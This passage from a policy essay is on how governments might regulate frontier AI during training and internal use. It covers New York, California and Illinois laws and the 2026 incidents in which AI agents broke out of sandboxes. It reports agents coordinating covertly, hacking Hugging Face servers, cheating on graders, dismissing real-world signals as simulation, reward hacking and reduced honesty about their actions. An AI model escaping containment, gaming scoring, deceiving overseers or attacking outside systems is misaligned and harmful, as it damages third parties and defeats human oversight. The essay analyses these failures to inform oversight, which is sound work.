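| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
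| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a shared computing project for research institutions. The exemption for colleges and universities depends on both the type of institution and the purpose of the work, whereas FDA's GLP rule does not consider the type of institution. The exemption probably makes little difference at present, because few universities could afford a training run above 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written before these laws, put the cost of such a run at more than $100 million.

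New York's filing requirement is closer to a licence for training than anything in California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement, which the company usually renews every two years, gives only its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and no information about its models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

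The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. An unreleased model has no outside users, so the company's in-house model comes under New York law only because the company has engineers there.

The new office that administers the act, inside New York's Department of Financial Services, can write regulations that could clarify some of the vague terms, for example by specifying what counts as extensive internal use. It can also consider further reporting requirements.

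From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the framework and reporting requirements. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

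The audit covers the rules on internal use, so someone outside the company should be able to check whether it did what its framework promised for the in-house model. However, the company writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. GLP has the same limit. At least one audit requirement also seems to assume that the model will be released. The developer has to keep the full audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which makes no sense for a model it never deploys.

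### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found three gaps. The simplest is that the rules' scope is unclear, and this problem is worst in the federal bill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. It would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model kept in-house. The developer would probably still have to take part in the programme, but Kwon and Casper think it could ignore that duty for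 years unless a whistleblower came forward.

The gap called static compliance concerns rules that check a model at particular times. Released models usually come in numbered versions because customers need them to stay the same for a while, but an internal model can change every day. A company might assess its model in January, then train it on the company's own code throughout February and connect it to more tools. Even if each change was small, the model may be much more capable by March, and the company decides which changes are big enough to matter. The state's next summary may describe a rather different model from the last one.

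Reactor owners also decide for themselves whether most changes need approval. But a research reactor needs only a few written evaluations a year, while an AI developer that wrote one for every change to an internal model might produce hundreds. The developer would need some fixed boundary, like the reactivity limit on reactor experiments.

The last gap is that regulators can't see internal models. User complaints, researchers' tests and press reports provide evidence about released models but not about internal ones. Officials may have the power to demand documents from a company that the law covers, but to establish that it is covered they need to know the model's size and use, which usually only the company knows. They can learn from New York's filing which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about. The quarterly summaries help, but they contain the company's conclusions without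 the test data behind them.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have inspectors on site, and with drug trials, whose plans FDA sees in advance. Both examples come from the stricter tiers. The NRC visits small research reactors only every two years, and FDA sees almost nothing of discovery research. The comparison therefore works only if an in-house frontier model is more like a power station or a clinical trial than a college reactor or a chemist's lab work, which is disputed. Even so, the NRC knows of every college reactor, its power and what its worst accident would do, while no state agency has that information about the in-house model.

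The gaps are hard to close in practice because a company that uses its model to write code is doing ordinary business and also finding out how well the model works, often at the same time. A strict rule would burden real experiments, and a loose one would let the company call everything an experiment. Companies also have trade secrets in these models, though Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information.

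### Federal pressure on the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

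The rules for internal use would depend largely on what replaced the state laws. Congress could adopt California's treatment of internal models and add auditors, as Illinois does. If it instead used the definition of deployment in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the company in the example might no longer have to send summaries and might face no penalty until it released the model.

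## Accidents during AI training and testing, and developers' limits on their own runs

A government that regulated AI models only from release would be assuming that they do little harm during training and testing. In 2026, models from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks had no internet access, and the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with tools) had no approved way to contact one another. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May one had used that service to reach the internet.

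An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know how much it mattered. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, cybersecurity evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again.

The evaluations measured how well the models could break into computers, so that OpenAI could choose suitable safeguards for release. Like the turbine test at Chernobyl, they were meant to make later operation safer. The agents had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

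Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents then took full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents' scores did not improve. Most agents already had the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, which it did not do.

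Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board.

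OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the weeks when the company could most easily have stopped the agents. OpenAI's own report covers those weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

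The models were more dangerous in testing than they would have been as products, because they ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it and found that the ChatGPT setup could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning covered many large training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

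### The misconfigured tests of Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, each involving a different organisation. These incidents also happened during cybersecurity testing, but an outside company ran the test environment. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do.

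The models could get online without breaking out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that someone had left internet access open by mistake, while the instructions told Claude it had none. One fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

The earliest incident was in April, and nobody noticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 published a software package. Anthropic told Casar that the model had correctly identified this as "a real-world attack if its environment were real" but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic gave that view some support in its August post,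 acknowledging that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the fact.

Anthropic did the first investigation itself and said it planned an independent review by METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a related case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

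### The September training run

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and got limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had already spent two months tightening its controls. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says the agent reached a public chatbot during a training task and information leaked as a result.

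OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI itself gave the account of what happened and decided when it was safe to start again.

### What the accidents depended on

All of these accidents happened during training or testing, so a model's release date is a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous. But each accident required a connection to the outside world, which Anthropic's contractor left open, the British testers provided, and OpenAI's isolation failed to block. Many AI experiments have no such connection, so the accidents support controls on capable models with tools but provide very little evidence about the rest of AI research.

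The tests were also unusually likely to go wrong. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A task with no solution increases the risk, because a persistent agent runs out of legitimate things to try. But the nature of the tests can't fully explain the accidents, since OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during reinforcement learning in May, and the September model was also in training.

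METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Readers would also need to know how many runs went smoothly to calculate a rate from such counts, and only the developers have that information.

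Isolation is also harder to verify than a reactor's power. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which agents work, but agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. After OpenAI rebuilt the system, it used its own models to attack it, and they found further ways to escape the virtual machines and to communicate between tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and added monitoring. A sandbox that holds this year's model may still not hold the next one, whereas the power of a 5-watt reactor stays the same from year to year.

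### Anthropic grades the training environment

A reinforcement learning environment is a task plus its tools, surroundings and scoring. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It built a program to detect escape attempts, and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better detector.

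The same model could therefore continue training on one task but not on another. Anthropic focused on tasks because some environments accidentally reward cheating, for instance when the only way to get a high score is to fool the scoring program. Developers call such cheating **reward hacking**, and a model that learns it may cheat elsewhere.

To test the idea, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. This is decent evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour. It doesn't establish how much they contributed to the July incidents, because Anthropic concentrated the worst environments in one run. Anthropic describes the connection to those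 incidents as a hypothesis.

Before July, Anthropic was already producing environments faster than staff could vet them, and in April it froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

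Outside testers now have to commit to a list of practices before they get unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- They should run tests with no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before a run, they should have the model try to escape while people watch closely.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution.
- A monitor should end any test in which the model goes outside its assigned scope.

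### OpenAI grades the model, then the stage

OpenAI's older rules mainly restricted release. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had reduced the risk enough. Only models at the next level, "Critical", also required safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with the California and European laws, covers released models and only some risks from internal use.

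In August 2026 OpenAI extended its controls to training. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved. It also required monitoring of all training and evaluation that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models. For the more capable Astra, which might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose.

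The strictest security rules applied to Astra and to cybersecurity work by any model. OpenAI therefore sorted its research by the model's ability, its access to tools and the subject of the work. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which would be hard to justify for a small model with no tools. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

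By November OpenAI was describing its work in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Isolation is tightest during research, because researchers don't yet know whether the model will behave as they intend. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, so models practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not specify what would have to improve before it relaxed the ban on live access.

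This reverses the usual pattern for reactors and drugs, where restrictions tend to increase as a product nears the market. At OpenAI, employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code once it reaches internal deployment. The reversal makes sense if the main danger is the model's own behavior, but it depends heavily on the review between stages. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks, and the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited use.

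### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI went further, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal form as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear and aviation companies have used such arguments for years. OpenAI doubts it can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve.

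*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (including training) as well as to deploy. But the usual definition of a safety case is narrower. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context", and think current AI safety cases need better foundations. Making a safety case for a training run is difficult because the run changes the system that the argument is about.

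OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on how the training discourages bad behaviour, how well the sandbox contains the model, and whether monitors would catch it misbehaving. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review that follows. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

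The company must also be ready to stop all affected runs if it discovers something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw. If OpenAI had followed that rule in the spring, it should have stopped the training long before July, because its staff noticed the internet access in late May. The rule relies on staff recognising that a small oddity undermines the case, which they failed to do at the time. That is easier when someone has written down that the agents have no internet access.

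OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

| Scheme | What sets the level | Who checks inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's environment controls, August 2026 | The risk of each training environment | Automated monitors, then staff reviewers |
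| OpenAI's monitoring rules, August 2026 | The model's capability, its tools and whether the work is cybersecurity | Safety, security and research teams |
| OpenAI's safety case guidelines, September 2026 | Whether the work is a frontier reinforcement learning run | A dissenting colleague, then senior leaders with vetoes |
| OpenAI's three stages, November 2026 | How close the model is to outside users | A safety review at each step, with possible review by an advisory group and a board committee |

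### Outside checks

In every row of the table, the developer sets the level and decides whether its own work meets it. Research reactor operators also judge many of their own experiments, but the NRC approves the limits first and can punish a licensee that exceeds them. No regulator approved any of these AI schemes, so a developer can change its limits when they become inconvenient.

OpenAI has begun to allow outside assessment of its work, and in November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can get access to unfinished models, training data, source code and the staff responsible.

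The terms for Apollo, reproduced in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it a team of six inside the company for four months and the right to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The evaluators also have no power to stop a run.

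### Pacing one company or the whole industry

A developer that slows its own training may let competitors overtake it. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, and says some of its senior leaders and many employees have signed a letter calling for more coordination. It also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it says were unrelated to any safety incident.

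Refusing to release a model does not necessarily slow training much. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. But the company hoped to use the same underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

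Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on model capabilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed any of these limits. Altman and Brockman published the idea a few hours after Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented his own proposals for legislation on the pace of development. InfoCom reports that the OpenAI plan leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

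OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers get much of that gain through reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss progress there. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

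## What could sort AI work into tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own ways to sort training and testing, but a government would need a rule it could write into law and enforce. Lawmakers could base the rule on training compute, the model's measured capability, what the model can access while it runs, the developer's stated purpose, or the developer's research spending. Trying these measures on three invented projects makes them easier to compare.

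A university group might download a small open model, whose developer has published its 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The group then trains the model further on examples of insecure code, using a computer with no network connection, to see whether it begins to misbehave in other ways. Researchers do run such experiments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a finding that this kind of training sometimes makes a model much more malicious and deceptive, even in conversations unrelated to code.

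A company has pre-trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and is about to start a reinforcement learning run that will use another 2 × 10^25. Its agents will have live internet access during the run. The company calls the result a research model and has no plans to release it. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research.

At another company, engineers use an unreleased frontier model every day to write code for products the company sells. The model, described earlier in the discussion of AI laws, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

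### Training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at a time. If the university group trains its model of 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens, it needs about 6 × 7 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.2 × 10^18. California's law begins to apply at 10^26 operations, about 24 million times as many.

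*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments settled on compute. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Compute is visible earlier, because a frontier run needs an enormous data centre and scarce chips. Belfield therefore thought regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies and leave everyone else alone.

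Like the 10 megawatts that the NRC used to use for testing facilities, the threshold is easy to check but doesn't have much of a technical basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research suggests models above 10^26 operations are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the threshold meant it as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

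Reasoning models have made compute a rougher measure of ability. Until 2024, developers mostly improved their models by pre-training larger ones on more text, so more compute usually meant more ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It was much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in the same subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small to fall under California's vetoed SB 1047. Within a few months another small OpenAI model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1.

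Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Developers once spent about 1 percent of a model's training compute on everything after pre-training. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. California counts this later training towards its compute threshold but gives every operation equal weight, so a run that makes a model much better at breaking into computers may add very little to the total.

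Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think. The compute a model uses while answering, called inference compute, doesn't count towards the threshold because it comes after training. A developer could get better results by letting the same model work on a problem for a hundred times as long, without adding to its training compute. It could also run many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents used the message board.

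In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI assumed that pre-training would remain the main source of progress. While it was, regulators could roughly forecast a model's ability from its compute and data, and they had only a few rich companies to watch. He thought that developers might be running out of text. One estimate put the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. If pre-training stalled, more companies could catch up with the leaders and look for other ways to improve their models, and regulators would have many more companies to watch.

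Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training had stalled, and in 2026 Anthropic's pre-training plans were still large enough that delaying them made news. But compute thresholds become less accurate even if pre-training keeps working, because developers now have other ways to improve a model. Caputo suggested that regulators also track inference compute, specialised training data and new methods. Data is probably a poor substitute for compute as a regulatory trigger, since developers can use one model to generate training data for another.

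It is also unclear which operations count toward a compute threshold. The company's reinforcement learning run brings its model to 8 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. Suppose the company also used 3 × 10^25 operations to generate practice problems for the run. If those count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other open questions, such as whether to count work repeated after a crash, or computation spent on a failed technique that added no ability. Two states could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

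The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers the run either way. But a lower threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and a regulator with few technical staff would have to spend time on them.

### Measured capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do. This resembles the NRC's current dose threshold for testing facilities, except that a reactor's owner can calculate the dose before the reactor is built. Before the reinforcement learning run, the company can test only the starting model and guess how much the run will add.

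Testing again at intervals during the run would be useful, but each result would describe the model as it was on the day of the test. The in-house coding model has the same problem if its developer keeps training it on the company's own code. Results also depend on the tools and time that testers provide. Testers who give the model ten minutes for a task may miss something it could do in ten hours.

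Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to a capability test is that it gives companies a reason to test less, because a worrying result would put a model in the stricter tier. Less testing would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Lawmakers could make the tests compulsory, but they would then need another measure to decide who must run them. Belfield's proposal uses compute to decide which models go through evaluation.

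The problem is easier to handle in drug safety. The FDA tells companies in advance what to study before a first human trial, so a company can't reach the trial by skipping a required rat study. A regulator could write a similar list for AI, but researchers still dispute which model behaviours are worrying and how to detect them, whereas toxicologists have had decades to agree on what a 28-day rat study should measure.

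The 7-billion-weight model in the university experiment would probably score low on any test of dangerous ability. But if the experiment works, the model will behave badly in tests of honesty, because the researchers trained it in a way they suspected would make it do so. A rule that counted bad behaviour as well as ability could therefore put the group in the stricter tier because its experiment succeeded.

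### Access

Developers decide what their systems can access, so they can describe that access before the work starts. The university's computer has no network connection. Agents in the reinforcement learning run can reach the whole internet, and the coding model can change the company's software. A rule based on access would put the university experiment in the lighter tier and both companies' projects in the stricter one.

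The nearest nuclear equivalent is the cap on how much reactivity an experiment can add to a reactor, since it limits the damage whatever the experimenter intends. Stix and colleagues, who reviewed how other industries oversee products before release, describe a similar limit in aviation. To test a new aircraft design in flight, an American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must estimate how many flights the test will take and name the area where they will happen. Because nobody yet knows how well the aircraft will fly, the FAA limits what it could hit by barring it from leaving that area or flying over densely populated places.

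An access rule for AI would have to cover the model's internet connection, its tools, its passwords and other credentials, the data it can read, and the number of copies running. It would also have to cover how the model's output is used. A model on an isolated computer can write a program that an engineer later copies to a company server, and the program then has whatever access the server gives it.

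Some dangers don't depend on a model's access. A model that could explain how to make a biological weapon would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, even on a computer with no connection. A thief could also copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Real access may differ from declared access, as it did in the Anthropic tests where Claude was told it was offline but wasn't, so an inspector would have to check the equipment as well as the paperwork.

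### Stated purpose

Purpose is the easiest measure to know in advance, because the developer only has to state it, but it is also the easiest to misstate. American reactor law and GLP depend on it, as does the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rule for new chemicals, which Stix and colleagues examine.

A company normally has to notify EPA before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes, but not if it makes only small quantities solely for research and development. EPA sets no numerical limit. It defines a small quantity as one no greater than is reasonably necessary for the research, so the limit on quantity also depends on purpose. The company must still review what it knows about the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the chemical.

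EPA has a separate procedure for test marketing, in which a company sells a new chemical to a limited number of customers to find out whether there is a market. The company needs EPA's permission and must show that the sales won't create an unreasonable risk. It has to state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum numbers of customers and people exposed. It must say how long the trial will last and how the trial differs from both research and full commercial production.

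This would suit the in-house coding model much better than a research exemption. Its developer could tell the regulator how many engineers would use the model, on which systems and for how long, and ask again before going beyond that. Stix and colleagues based their proposal on the test-marketing limits. Under it, an oversight board would write rules on which staff can use an AI company's internal model and for what. The board could consist of outsiders or be a team within a government agency. But the proposal only recommends this to companies, so none would have to accept such a board.

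Other rules in the review apply regardless of purpose. In the United States, anyone, including a university studying a vaccine, must register with the government before keeping ebolavirus or certain other dangerous agents and toxins. Applicants must have plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and go through a security check. A company that wants to test a new pesticide before selling it needs a permit and must supply the results of earlier toxicity tests.

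Stix and colleagues think advanced AI is more like these agents, chemicals and pesticides than like a reactor or an aircraft, because the harm could spread quickly and widely and be hard to reverse. Their review makes a good case that regulation can start before release. It is weaker evidence of how strict early regulation usually is, because it concentrates on industries where the government already oversees products before sale. Also, Ebolavirus is on the government's list because people know what it does, but nobody knows that about a model still in training.

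A purpose rule would put the university experiment in the lighter tier, where it seems to belong. It would also put the reinforcement learning run there, since the company describes the model as research and doesn't intend to sell it. That description may be honest. OpenAI also didn't plan to release the models it began training in May 2026.

The coding model should end up in the stricter tier, because engineers use it to make products. But they also learn how well it works every time they use it, so its developer could call all of that use a test. Duke Power had a much weaker case for calling its Oconee reactors research, and it still got research licences for them.

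### The developer's research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and lawmakers could count spending on computing alone. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

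A company knows last year's spending and has a budget for this year's, so it can tell in advance whether the law will cover it. The companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, so lawmakers wouldn't have to revise the threshold as often. A spending test would also cover a company that trains a frontier model but sells nothing, which California's revenue test mostly exempts.

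Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a very capable model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

A company rule also removes the need to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new. The developer could report at regular intervals on what it had found in all its models, instead of filing a report on each new one, and tell the regulator about major decisions between reports. That would work fairly well for an in-house model that changes every day.

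Ball and Ramakrishnan take their example from finance, where regulators supervise the bank because its mistakes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug regulators instead approve each drug, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through what the company does later, and drug development changes little from year to year. Among the rules for reactors, Britain's site licence is probably the closest to bank supervision, since it applies to an operator and covers everything it does on the site.

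The American cost test for reactors is also based on the owner's spending, but it works in the opposite direction. A reactor stays in the lighter class when a larger share of the spending goes to research, whereas spending more on research would put an AI developer in the stricter class. This difference makes sense if AI research is itself the hazard.

A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer to that, but they think the leading companies would still need special rules.

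Spending is a poor way to sort activities because a spending test applies to the whole company. Suppose a large developer repeats the university experiment on the same small model and the same kind of disconnected computer. Under a spending test alone, the law would cover the company's experiment but not the university's, though the hazard is the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that every activity inside a covered company should have identical duties. But lawmakers who wanted lighter rules for the company's small experiments would need another measure to identify them.

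### Where the measures disagree

The table uses California's threshold for compute and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion for spending.

| Measure | University experiment, offline | Reinforcement learning run with internet access | In-house coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Lighter | Lighter, unless generated data counts | Stricter |
| Measured capability | Lighter, unless bad behaviour counts | Unknown before the run | Stricter, if tests are up to date |
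| Access | Lighter | Stricter | Stricter |
| Stated purpose | Lighter | Lighter | Stricter, but open to dispute |
| Developer's research spending | Lighter | Stricter | Stricter |

The measures give mostly the same results for the university experiment and the coding model, but different results for the reinforcement learning run, the project most like the ones that went wrong in 2026. Only access and research spending put that run in the stricter tier before it starts.

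The result depends partly on the compute threshold and the company's research spending. Under the EU's lower compute threshold, the run would also be in the stricter tier. If the company spent $300 million a year on research instead of $2 billion, it would fall below the spending threshold, and access would be the only remaining measure that clearly identified the run in advance.

### A hazard nobody can calculate

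The hardest objection to a lighter tier for AI is that nobody may know how dangerous the work is until it is under way. A research reactor's owner can calculate the worst accident from the fuel, the power and the building, and the NRC can check the calculation. A phase 1 trial has a planned dose and a list of volunteers. The developer of a frontier model can't make a comparable calculation, because the hazard depends on abilities that the model doesn't yet have.

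Scaling laws don't solve this, because they let a developer forecast how well a model will predict the next token, which is what perplexity measures. A model that gave the correct next token a 25 percent chance every time would have a perplexity of 4, and more compute and data lower perplexity fairly predictably. But nobody can tell from a forecast perplexity whether a model will find a way out of its sandbox. Caputo notes that models have sometimes shown abilities that nobody expected from their training.

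Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Some may not be settled until training ends or later. If so, a regulator that sorted models by danger would have to assign each model a tier when it knew least about that model's dangers.

Drug regulators can't always measure a hazard in advance either, but they can limit how many people are exposed to it. Nobody knew what TGN1412 would do to human T cells, and the calculated safe dose was far too high. Only six men were harmed, because only six had received the drug.

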